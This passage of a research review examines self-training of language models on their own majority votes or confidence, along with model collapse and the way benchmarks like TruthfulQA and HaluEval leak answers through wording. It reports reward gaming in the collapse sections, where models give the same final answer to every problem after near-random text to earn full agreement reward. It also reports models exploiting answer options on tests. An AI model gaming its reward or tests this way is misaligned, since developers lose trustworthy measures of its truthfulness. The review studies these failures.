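Before training, the expected number of right answers is 60 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.3 = 54. Afterwards it is 60, so the model makes six fewer false statements per hundred. But training has not corrected any of the majority answers, and the model now gives the same wrong answer to 40 questions every time. A developer who sampled ten answers to one of those questions before training would have seen some disagreement 97% of the time, and could have checked the answer or had the model abstain. After training, all ten answers would agree, so the developer would not have that warning.

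Taking more samples doesn't solve this. With five samples per question, the majority vote is right 84% of the time on the 60 easier questions and 16% of the time on the 40 harder ones, so about 57 of the 100 labels are right. With a very large number of samples, that rises only to 60. More samples remove the errors that come from an unlucky draw, but they make the label more reliably wrong when the model's most probable answer is false. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources of error in its analysis of majority-vote labels with DPO. Without outside information, a label of the second kind generally looks just like a correct one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

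When the model votes again after each round of training, each round strengthens the majority that sets the next round's reward. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analyse a reward of 1 for agreeing with the majority, with a penalty, weighted by β, for straying from the previous round's model. If a round reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty, it multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a probability of 0.7 rises to 0.86, then 0.95, then 0.98. Real training moves only part of the way each round, but they prove that the majority answer's probability still approaches 1 as long as the majority doesn't change, whether or not the answer is true.

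Rewarding confidence directly has much the same effect. *Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the probability that two sampled answers match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. In the example, this is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always gives the same answer, whether that answer is true or false.

### Confirmation bias in image recognition

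Researchers saw this problem before large language models existed. In *pseudo-labelling*, an image classifier learns from a few labelled pictures, predicts labels for many more, and then trains on those predictions. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that a classifier trained with a simple version of this method overfitted to its own wrong predictions, which they call confirmation bias. Training on a wrong prediction makes the classifier more confident in it, which makes the error harder to correct.

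Their main remedy was *mixup*, which blends two pictures and their labels, so that the target might be 70% cat and 30% dog. This discourages extreme confidence. With 4,000 labelled pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, mixup reduced the error rate from 11.4% to 7.2%. With only 500 labelled pictures, the error rate was still 32.1%, because a batch of 100 pictures contained only about one with a true label, too few to correct the bad guesses. Arazo and colleagues therefore set a minimum number of truly labelled pictures per batch, which also reduced the bias, but a language model that trains entirely on its own labels has no true labels to include.

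### Scores that rise and then collapse

In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried reinforcement learning with rewards that came only from the model. Nearly all used mathematics, where results are easy to check. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that agreed with the majority. On two of their three training sets, the model improved about as much on new problems as a model trained with the correct answers.

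On the third set, 17,398 harder problems called DAPO, scores at first rose as fast as they did with true answers. They peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, while the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. A model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself, so it earns the full reward. Longer training on one of the easier sets also ended in collapse.

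Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, rewarded three measures of the model's certainty instead of a vote. Most models improved for about 20 steps and then declined, some of them to below their starting point. The early gains were also less impressive than they looked. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on a test of 500 mathematics problems, which counts an answer only if it appears in a box:

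| Training steps | Right answers in the required format | Right answers in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

The model gained 28 points on the test by learning to put its answers in the box, but it didn't solve any more problems. (The paper gives 235 right answers after 40 steps, but its breakdown adds up to 261, so the totals for right and wrong answers are probably swapped.) Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little. Zhang and colleagues also observed that words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer during training. Models often use these words when they reconsider, so the model may have become too quick to accept its first idea.

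He et al. ran the most thorough search for a way to prevent the collapse, testing five rewards based on agreement or confidence and adjusting the settings for each. Performance rose and then fell in almost every run, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

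They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, training only made the model's most likely answer more likely. In the other three, the most likely answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

Collapse is common but doesn't happen in every run. Wang and colleagues compared four label-free methods on five small models and six tests. Of the 120 runs, 19 collapsed before the end, and 11 of those used RENT, a method that rewards confidence. None of the runs with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model, collapsed.

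### How these failures fit with the reported successes

Li and colleagues report large gains from rewarding self-confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the questions from one mathematics competition, without the answers, and its accuracy on the same kind of 500-problem test rose from 51.4% to 72.6%. This doesn't contradict the reports of collapse, because they trained for only 10 or 20 steps, and the models in *No Free Lunch* began to decline at about 20. Part of the gain may again come from format, since Li and colleagues say the original model often failed to function properly in their evaluation.

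Other successes are harder to attribute to formatting. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* reports that training on the test questions without their answers raised scores by up to twelve points on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. On new mathematics problems, the method did as well as training with true answers.

Wilson and colleagues found evidence that training on a majority vote can even correct a model's mistakes. This is impossible in the example with 100 questions, which treats each question separately, but in a real model all questions share the same parameters. At practical batch sizes, more than 99% of the change in the model's answer to a problem comes from the other problems in the batch rather than from its own label. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update still made right answers more likely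 on 82% of them. After 20 steps, the model got 13 right out of 66 difficult test problems that it had originally got wrong by majority vote, about three times as many as new samples from an unchanged model would get right by chance.

True labels still did better in the longer run. On the full test, the share of problems where the majority answer was correct rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote labels and to 84.5% with true ones. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues measured, the errors added up slightly faster than random errors would, which suggests that they were not completely scattered.

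### Does this carry over from mathematics to facts?

The benefits of this training will probably carry over from mathematics to facts less well than the dangers. Practice on one algebra problem can improve the method a model uses on another, so correct labels can outweigh a wrong one. Facts are more separate, so learning that Mukesh Ambani was born in Aden doesn't help a model correct a wrong date for *Lady Bird*. Wrong answers in mathematics also tend to come from different slips, whereas false beliefs about the world often have a common source in the training text.

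Some of Wang and colleagues' results come closer to factual knowledge. They trained models on the questions of each test, without answers, and then measured accuracy on the same questions. These are the results for their own method, on mathematics and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options:

| Model | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50.7% → 62.9% | 24.1% → 28.8% |
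| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.5% → 73.3% | 29.6% → 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.0% → 80.3% | 34.3% → 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 73.2% → 78.2% | 25.8% → 29.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.3% → 58.4% | 26.4% → 28.0% |

The average gain was about 10 points in mathematics and 2 in science. Li and colleagues' method also had small and mixed effects on GPQA, where one model lost 3.4 points and another gained 2.7. These models started close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the results are weak evidence about stronger models. GPQA also requires reasoning, not just knowledge. Still, the results fit the expectation that self-agreement helps less when a model doesn't know the answer.

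Collapse into a single answer should also happen on factual questions, because the reward causes it regardless of subject. The obvious single answer is "I don't know". If the vote counts abstentions as answers, a model that always abstains always matches the majority vote.

### Training on generated text over generations

Related experiments train each model on text from the previous one. This can lose facts even if nobody labels anything. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's texts mentions where a minor poet was born, and the next model learns only from 1,000 texts chosen at random from that model's output. The chance that none of them mentions the birthplace is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, neither the new model nor any later one can learn it.

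Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, found that over repeated rounds of training, factual accuracy fell while the text stayed fluent and sounded confident. How soon this happened depended heavily on the format of the instructions. *ForTIFAI* (2025) follows a passage about the basketball player Michael Jordan's gambling through six rounds. A model can't take back a wrong word, so it continues with whatever fits, and the text can drift into a coherent but false story.

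Keeping the original data helps a great deal. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes work in which training each model on the original data plus all the data generated so far prevented the collapse. *Synthetic Data Distorts Models* cites an early study in which even 10% real data slowed the decline significantly.

It is less clear how much original data a model needs in the long run. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves, for a simplified statistical model, that mixing in a steady share of real data works better than a gradually shrinking share, which eventually fails. But the original share also shrinks when generated text accumulates. If each generation adds as much text as the original data contained, that share falls to a tenth after nine generations. The two results may be compatible because accumulation also keeps the early generated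 text, which is still close to the original.

The theories also conflict on whether a model can prevent the loss on its own. *How Recursive Training Collapses* proves that collapse is unavoidable without outside intervention. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* proves that, under certain conditions, a model can avoid collapse by discarding its low-confidence outputs. These conditions presumably require confidence to be a good guide to quality, which is doubtful for common misconceptions.

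*Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* (Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues) describes the evidence on collapse in language models as fragmented, because studies measure collapse in different ways. Most of this evidence also concerns a harsher process than the methods in the earlier sections, in which a new model is trained only on generated text. A model that trains briefly on a thousand of its own answer pairs keeps most of what it learned from human text.

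### Which remedies work?

Filtering by confidence takes little compute and helps. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share f of the answers agree with the majority, each of them is reinforced with a weight of √((1 − f)/f). This weight is 0.33 when 90% agree but 1.73 when only 25% do, so each answer is reinforced most strongly when its label is least reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) addresses this by rewarding answers only when the vote is clear. Shafayat and colleagues found that training only on the third of the DAPO dataset with the strongest majorities prevented collapse over three passes through the data. The model did about as well as one trained with true answers on the whole dataset.

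However, this filter lets confident mistakes through, just as an abstention threshold does. In the example with 100 questions, every majority answer has a confidence of 0.7, so no threshold separates the 60 right answers from the 40 wrong ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that a range of safeguards reduce confirmation bias, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

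Fixed labels address the collapse more directly. If the original model labels all the questions once, giving the same answer to everything no longer earns a reward. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, this made training much more stable and worked about as well as constant relabelling. Shrivastava and colleagues also avoided a collapse by keeping labels fixed. Wilson and colleagues, however, recommend labels from the current model. They found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate but moved the model much less in the direction that true labels would. For factual questions, where relabelling helps little, the stability of fixed labels probably matters more, although wrong labels are never corrected.

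Penalising distance from a fixed reference model has worked less well. Shafayat et al. and the *No Free Lunch* experiments both used such a penalty, and scores fell anyway. He et al. varied its strength without preventing the decline. Their formula suggests why. If the reference model never changes, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β) only once, where β is the penalty's strength. With β = 1, a probability of 0.7 can't rise above 0.86. With the 0.005 used in *No Free Lunch*, the factor is e^200, which is practically no limit. A stronger penalty would also reduce the benefit. In the example with 100 questions, β = 1 would leave sampled accuracy at 57% instead of 60%. GRATH also declined less with a fixed reference model, but it improved more slowly.

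Evidence on the value of fresh questions is mixed. Wilson and colleagues recommend new and varied questions, because errors can build up when questions are repeated. But He and colleagues found that training on 512 or more problems led to collapse, while training on 32 or 128 did not. They suggest that a model can memorise its answers to a small set without changing its general behaviour. In one run, nearly all of the 32 majority answers were wrong, and the model still improved on other competition problems. With factual questions, a similar improvement would not justify making the model certain of about 30 false answers.

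Early stopping is the simplest remedy for a score that rises and then falls. Shafayat et al. set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on other tests peaked at nearly the same time. But finding the peak requires true answers, so a method that relies on early stopping is not entirely label-free. A sudden jump in self-agreement can warn of collapse without labels, though it would not reveal misconceptions that strengthen gradually. He et al. propose using the point of collapse to measure how well a model is suited to reinforcement learning, and say that this requires no true labels. That is hard to reconcile with their definition of the point as the step at which the reward's accuracy falls below 1%, because measuring that accuracy requires true answers.

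A developer who needs some true labels anyway can also use them for training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that training on true labels for selected questions the model had labelled wrongly substantially reduced collapse. The best strategy used the answer key to choose those questions, so a developer without the key may not be able to match its results.

A small trusted test set has to measure more than accuracy. In the example with 100 questions, sampled accuracy rises throughout training, from 54% to 60%, so early stopping would never trigger, and the developer would keep a model that gives its 40 wrong answers with full confidence. Tracking the model's confidence in its wrong answers would reveal the problem. The set should also include common misconceptions, because self-training is most likely to strengthen those errors, and it can't be too small. With 174 questions and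 an accuracy of about 60%, the standard error is 3.7 points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline of a point or two.

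## Do higher test scores mean more truthful answers?

Most of the largest gains reported so far are on TruthfulQA. GRATH and SeaPO raised MC1 scores, and ICM's best-known result comes from judging the answers that TruthfulQA supplies. These results aren't strong evidence that the models got better at recognizing true answers, because TruthfulQA's true answers also tend to differ from the false ones in wording, and a model could raise its score by learning those differences instead.

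### Solving TruthfulQA with the question hidden

In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja pointed out that many items in the original multiple-choice version give away the answer. One item asks what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake. In short, the options are:

1. Nothing happens.
2. You fall in the lake.
3. You die.
4. You fall in love with yourself.
5. You fall in the lake (in slightly different words).
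6. You drown.

The question can be answered from the options alone. Options 2 and 5 mean the same thing, so neither can be the single correct answer. The first option is the odd one out because all the others describe something happening to you, and it is the correct answer.

Turner went through 256 questions by hand. Random guessing would get 22.4% of them right, and always picking the odd one out would get 73%. A simple decision tree combines the two tricks by using whichever one leaves fewer options and guessing among those. In theory it should reach 79.6%, although a labelling error may have made this figure slightly too high. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the tricks without seeing the questions, it got 66.6%. GPT-4, which could see the questions, scored 60% at its release.

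A model can use these tricks only if it sees all the options together. The original MC1 scoring computes the probability of each answer separately, as in the mirror example, so the model can't compare the options. Odd-one-out reasoning therefore can't explain GRATH's gain. It matters more for studies that show a model every option and ask it to choose, which *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* describes as common.

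### The two-option replacement

TruthfulQA's creators responded within weeks with a version that has one correct and one incorrect answer per question. They picked each incorrect answer by hand to express the relevant misconception, and kept the two answers similar in format and length where they could.

They also checked whether models had been using the shortcut. If the extra options gave useful clues, capable models should have scored higher on the old version than the new one. Nearly all scored higher on the new one, and the two sets of scores were highly correlated. The creators conclude that past results are probably valid, but recommend the new version in case future models exploit the old one.

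The comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds. A random guesser scores 50% with two options and about 22% on the old version, so most models should score higher with two options even if they had used some clues on the old version. Newer models may also behave differently. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, a 2026 conference paper, tested 27 models on 15 sets of questions, with and without the answer options. Models trained to reason at length were especially good at using the options, and making the wrong options harder did not reliably prevent this.

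The new version has its own weakness, since a model can learn to pick most of the correct answers without seeing the questions. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on half of the answer pairs without showing it any questions. It then picked the correct answer in 83% of the other half.

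Some of that 83% probably comes from knowledge. A model can recognise "you get seven years of bad luck" as a superstition without seeing the question about mirrors. To measure how much the wording alone reveals, researchers need a classifier with no knowledge of the world.

### Six clues in the wording

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, built such a classifier for the 790 pairs in the two-option version. It is a logistic regression that looks at one answer at a time and uses six features:

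- whether the answer opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how often it hedges, with words such as "may" or "usually"
- how many words it has
- how long the words are on average
- how varied its vocabulary is

With these features alone, the classifier labelled 68.9% of answers correctly. Its score for ranking true answers above false ones was 0.715, where 0.5 is chance. Without the two negation features, the ranking score fell to 0.592. The counts for three words show why:

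| Word | True answers containing it (of 790) | False answers containing it (of 790) |
|---|---|---|
| no | 195 | 49 |
| not | 96 | 38 |
| nothing | 61 | 0 |

An answer that contains "nothing" is always true in this test. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly legitimate, because the right reply to a question about a myth is often that nothing happens or that no such thing exists. But a model would also score higher if it merely became more likely to deny things.

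Unlike the odd-one-out trick, this clue works even when a test scores each answer separately. GRATH's rise from 30% to 55% on MC1 means about 200 more questions answered correctly. Up to 352 of the true answers contain one of the three words, compared with at most 87 of the false ones. A general shift towards denials could therefore produce a gain of that size, although nobody has checked whether it did.

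Style could have a greater effect on the results from judging ready-made answers, because those models trained on TruthfulQA's own answers and could learn their style directly. The six-feature classifier's 68.9% is higher than the 63.0% that CCS scored in the ICM experiments, though the two tests used different selections of answers. ICM's 90.9% is far too high for these six features alone to explain, but wording could have contributed to it, as the consistency rule did. Style could also be one reason the probes that Cho and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA worked so poorly on other datasets.

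### A cleaned set of 476 pairs

Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that gave the most away. They score each pair by

b = Σ |β_f| · |Δ_f|

where β_f is the classifier's weight on feature f, and Δ_f is the difference between the true and false answers on that feature, in standard deviations. The sum includes only features for which the difference points the same way as in the dataset as a whole.

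For example, suppose the true answer is "Nothing happens" and the false one is "You will fall in the lake". The true answer has one more negation. With an invented weight of 0.8 and an invented standard deviation of 0.6, this adds 0.8 × (1/0.6) = 1.33. The true answer is also four words shorter, but length adds nothing because true answers in TruthfulQA are slightly longer on average (9.4 words against 8.6).

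The program removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats until the ranking score is 0.53 or lower. It then puts back any pair that doesn't raise the ranking score above that limit. This left 476 pairs, on which the classifier was right 52.2% of the time. Fourteen models rank in much the same order on the cleaned set as on the full one, with a rank correlation of 0.915. For random subsets of the same size, the correlation averaged about 0.96.

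Cleaning makes the question set less useful for studying misconceptions. It kept only 6 of 22 pairs about superstitions and 3 of 16 about nutrition, compared with 14 of 16 about misquotations. The cleaned set therefore has few questions of the kind on which self-training seems most likely to go wrong.

To see whether classifiers really learn the style, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write new pairs with the usual clues reversed, and kept 131 after checking them against written sources. The false answers open with a negation and hedge, while the true ones are short, plain statements. They then trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models, using either the full TruthfulQA or the cleaned set. These are three of the results, where guessing would score 50%:

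| Model | Reversed clues, trained on full set | Reversed clues, trained on cleaned set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 43.5% | 58.0% |

Llama's 26.7% is far worse than guessing, so its classifier must have relied on misleading wording. Cleaning led to a statistically significant improvement for five of the nine models. The other four changed less, and some of them had already done fairly well. Training on true and false answers can therefore teach a classifier to detect style instead of truth, even when every label is correct.

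### A much larger leak in HaluEval

HaluEval is a widely used test in which a model has to tell accurate answers from ones made up by another language model. In its question-answering part, the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones average 2.3. The six-feature classifier labelled 94.4% of the answers correctly, with a ranking score of 0.973. Without the features for length and vocabulary, its ranking score dropped to 0.544.

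Other tests have the same problem. Namjoo and colleagues found that HaluBench, a newer test, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples directly from HaluEval. MedHallu, a medical test that pairs a reference answer with a false one written by a model, had a ranking score of 0.821, and length accounted for only part of that score.

The leak might also help explain the earlier finding that the model trained with GRATH scored lower when the worked examples in the prompt came from HaluEval instead of TruthfulQA. If the HaluEval examples had short correct answers and long incorrect ones, they would have encouraged the model to write its own pairs the same way, and training on those pairs would mostly have taught it to be brief.

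### Could self-generated pairs teach style?

A model asked to write a wrong answer may make it recognisably different from the right one, for example longer, more specific or more dramatic. DPO would then lower the loss by making that style less likely, whether or not the model learned anything about truth. This is an inference, and no published study appears to have tested it directly on answer pairs that a model wrote for its own training.

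The closest evidence comes from a second set of 131 pairs by Namjoo and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one true and one plausible but false answer to each question, which is almost the same task a model does in GRATH. It was also told not to think about length, negation or hedging. A six-feature classifier trained only on TruthfulQA still picked the true answer in 59.5% of these pairs, and one trained on the cleaned set did so in 67.9%. The standard error for guessing on 131 pairs is 4.4 points, so the second result is very unlikely to be chance and the first is borderline. Even when a strong model tries to write naturally, its false answers seem to differ detectably from its true ones.

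A model can also do better than guessing on multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. In Chandak and colleagues' experiments, a classifier that saw only the answer options scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. On MMLU-Pro, which adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, the classifier scored 41%, where guessing gets 10%.

Models also pick up style quickly. *WorldPM* (2025) studied models that learn to predict which of two answers people prefer. Very early in training, they were right on 82% of the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer. With more data and larger models, the predictions depended less on style. Self-training experiments have mostly used small models and short runs, the conditions under which style should matter most.

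*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested for a related confusion, between what is true and what sounds true. Its prompts contained labelled examples of obviously true or false claims, such as "the Renaissance began in Japan." The model then had to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. Performance rose and fell during pre-training instead of improving steadily. A model that judges claims by whether they sound true could also write and label its answer pairs on that basis.

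Style may not explain all of the higher scores. GRATH's pairs came from science questions, whose correct answers seldom deny anything, so they probably didn't teach the model the habit of denial that TruthfulQA rewards. The six worked examples in GRATH's prompt are a more likely source, since they came from TruthfulQA's primer. Style also can't easily explain the improvement that Tian and colleagues found in biographies, where the test checks each claim against Wikipedia.

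### A simple test for the style hypothesis

A researcher with a set of self-generated pairs could test for this in an afternoon:

1. Compute the six features for both answers in each pair.
2. Train a logistic regression to pick the answer labelled correct on four fifths of the pairs, and test it on the rest. Repeat until every pair has been in the test group once.
3. Compare the result with 50%. For GRATH's 1,092 pairs, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, so anything above 53% or so would be hard to put down to chance.
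4. Remove the most revealing pairs, as Namjoo and colleagues did, and train the language model again. As a control, train another copy on the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

The last step matters most, because a difference in style doesn't prove the model learned from it. If the gain on TruthfulQA disappeared only in the cleaned run, style would be the likely cause. If the gain remained, at least these six features could be ruled out. The test would be especially useful on GRATH's second round, where the correct answer about cells shrank from a sentence to one word.

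A developer could also prevent the problem when making the pairs. *EAVer* (2026) trains a model to check the claims in long texts by searching for evidence. The two versions in each of its 794 preference pairs have the same searches, notes and wording, and differ only in the verdict on whether the evidence supports a claim. The better verdict is "unsupported" in 405 pairs and "supported" in 389, so the model can't succeed by always giving the same verdict.

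The same approach would work for many short factual answers. "The 1992 Olympics were in Barcelona" and "The 1992 Olympics were in Los Angeles" differ only in the city. The approach is harder to apply to misconceptions, because "nothing happens" and "you get seven years of bad luck" can't easily share wording.

### What multiple choice leaves out

People usually ask a language model a question without listing the possible answers. GRATH showed how far apart the two situations can be, since its headline model chose true answers more often but wrote far fewer of them. Chandak and colleagues measured the difference on difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check written answers exactly. They scored agreement with the exact check on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

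| Way of grading Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the written answer without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B compares the written answer with the reference | 0.97 |

Most of the disagreement in the first row came from problems that the model got right only when it could see the options. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters was more reliable when given the right answer than a judge with 671 billion parameters that wasn't given it. TruthfulQA already lists true and false reference answers for every question, so researchers could grade written answers this way with little extra effort.

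Multiple-choice scores also don't measure whether a model's answers are informative or whether it would have declined to answer. Suppose training teaches a model to say "I don't know" instead of naming the wrong king. Its ranking of the listed kings may not change, so MC1 would miss the gain in truthfulness. If the model starts declining questions it used to answer correctly, MC1 would miss that too.

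### Contamination

TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been online since 2021, so newer models' pre-training data may include them, a problem researchers call contamination. Namjoo and colleagues warn that their cleaned set has the same problem because all of its pairs come from the public test.

Comparing a model before and after self-training partly controls for test answers in the pretraining data, since both versions were pretrained on the same text. But a model could have stored a test answer without usually giving it, and self-training is meant to bring out this kind of knowledge. Its TruthfulQA score would then rise more than its score on new questions about other misconceptions. No published experiment seems to have separated this effect from a general gain in truthfulness.

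Private questions are the most direct safeguard against memorisation. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the public questions from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, along with questions that had become too easy, and revised faulty ones. It found that across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that models had memorised the public ones.

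### How current tests score truthfulness

SimpleQA Verified is Google's improved version of an OpenAI test. It has 1,000 short questions, mostly about dates, people, numbers and places, and gives no answer options. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. AA-Omniscience works in a similar way and covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. The tests differ mainly in how they score a model that declines to answer.

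Suppose that model A gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 50. Model B answers everything and gets half right.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | 10 | 50 |
| Share of all questions right | 40% | 50% |
| F1, Google's score for SimpleQA Verified | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| AA-Omniscience net score | 30 | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 17% | 100% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For model A this is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8/(0.4 + 0.8) = 0.533. The two models have almost the same F1, although B makes five times as many false statements. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that weren't fully correct, or 10/60 for model A.

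The research group Epoch AI runs its own version of the test and reports only the share of questions answered correctly. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2% when given only the question. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told models in a short instruction that the test is a guessing game and asked for their best guess. Among the models it retested, the share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The scores are now better for comparing what models know, but they no longer show how often a model would state a falsehood in normal use, and a model that had learned to decline would get no credit for it.

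### Results for leading models

Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December 2025 that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Several stronger models have come out since. Contamination is a concern with this test too, because Epoch AI suspects Qwen3-Max-Instruct had seen the questions.

When AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44 in Artificial Analysis' rankings. The October 2026 version is harder for most models. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results, at 67.

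Claude Fable 5.2 also has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Since the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, Claude Fable 5.2 must give about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and decline or be only partly right on the other 9 or so. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. That rate is measured only over the questions a model doesn't get right, so Gemini 4 Carbon gives at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. Declining to answer is not a falsehood, so Gemini 4 Carbon is more truthful on this test, although Claude Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly and has the higher net score.

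A low hallucination rate means little unless you also know the model's accuracy. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8%. On the earlier version, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%. Such small models can't know most of the answers, so they must be declining to answer nearly every question they don't know the answer to.

Scores on short questions are also weak evidence about long answers, where a model chooses which claims to make. FActScore and LongFact test long answers, and there are now also tests based on professional work. Harvey LAB-AA, another test on Artificial Analysis' site, has 120 private legal tasks and checks each finished document against its sources. A document gets no credit if it contains a significant made-up claim, even if it meets every other requirement. These tasks are closer to how people use current models, but they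 test faithfulness to the supplied documents more than knowledge of the world.

### Self-generated data on the current tests

No method that relies entirely on a model's own labels appears to have a published result on SimpleQA Verified or AA-Omniscience. GRATH and the first confidence-based methods are older than both tests, but newer work often still uses older tests. For example, *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), which uses a model's own continuations to improve its pre-training, measures factuality with FActScore, HaluEval, MC1 and MC2.

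Two variants of the method differ in how they compare the continuations. Switching from one to the other raised the score on HaluEval's summaries from 77.9 to 87.6, but changed MC1 only from 25.3 to 24.7 and the FActScore comparison from 67.9 to 68.4. The HaluEval jump may have more to do with length than with factuality, since HaluEval's made-up texts tend to be longer than its accurate ones. A reader who saw only that score would think the second variant was much more factual.

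The closest to an exception is the K2 Team's abstention data, which the team sampled with AA-Omniscience's prompt. But the data draw on outside passages, and the team does not report their effect separately.

The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. A team could train one copy of an open model on its own answer pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels shuffled, then test both on SimpleQA Verified with and without permission to decline. The shuffled copy would show how much of any change comes from the format of the data. Counting right, wrong and declined answers separately would show whether the model answered more questions correctly or only declined more often.

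## How do self-made labels compare with labels checked against outside evidence?

A developer who wants to avoid human labelling can have the model write the answers and an outside judge check them. An outside judge can catch a confident misconception, which the model's own labels tend to miss, but each kind of judge also makes its own errors.

| Judge | What it adds | Errors it brings |
|---|---|---|
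| Search engine | Evidence on most public topics, including recent events | Irrelevant or unreliable pages, and silence on obscure truths |
| Reference text, such as a Wikipedia article | A fixed source that anyone can check again | A true claim that the article leaves out may count as false |
| Known answers | A clear standard for short questions | A right answer in unexpected wording may count as wrong |
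| Stronger model | Broad knowledge without any lookup | Its own misconceptions, and its taste in style |

One would expect outside labels to produce the more truthful model. In the closest comparison so far, they came second.

### The same texts with two filters

In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) had three models of about 7 billion parameters write ten texts on each of thousands of people, stories and medical terms. Another model split the texts into single claims. One filter kept the claims that MiniCheck, a small checking model, judged to be supported by the relevant Wikipedia text. The other kept the claims that a probe of the writing model's own activations rated as true. A language model then merged the remaining claims into new texts for SFT, with a refusal wherever no claim remained.

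Shorter texts tend to be more accurate, so the researchers kept the same number of claims under both filters. They also trained models on the same number of randomly chosen claims. The table shows the share of correct claims after training.

| Model and subject | No training | Random claims | Wikipedia filter | Model's own filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biographies | 29.6% | 53.4% | 69.5% | 76.6% |
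| Mistral, plots | 13.6% | 52.1% | 67.5% | 70.9% |
| Mistral, medical | 34.6% | 41.1% | 60.9% | 68.8% |
| Llama 2, biographies | 31.6% | 42.2% | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2, plots | 47.4% | 50.5% | 59.1% | 59.2% |
| Llama 2, medical | 33.2% | 41.2% | 57.9% | 65.1% |

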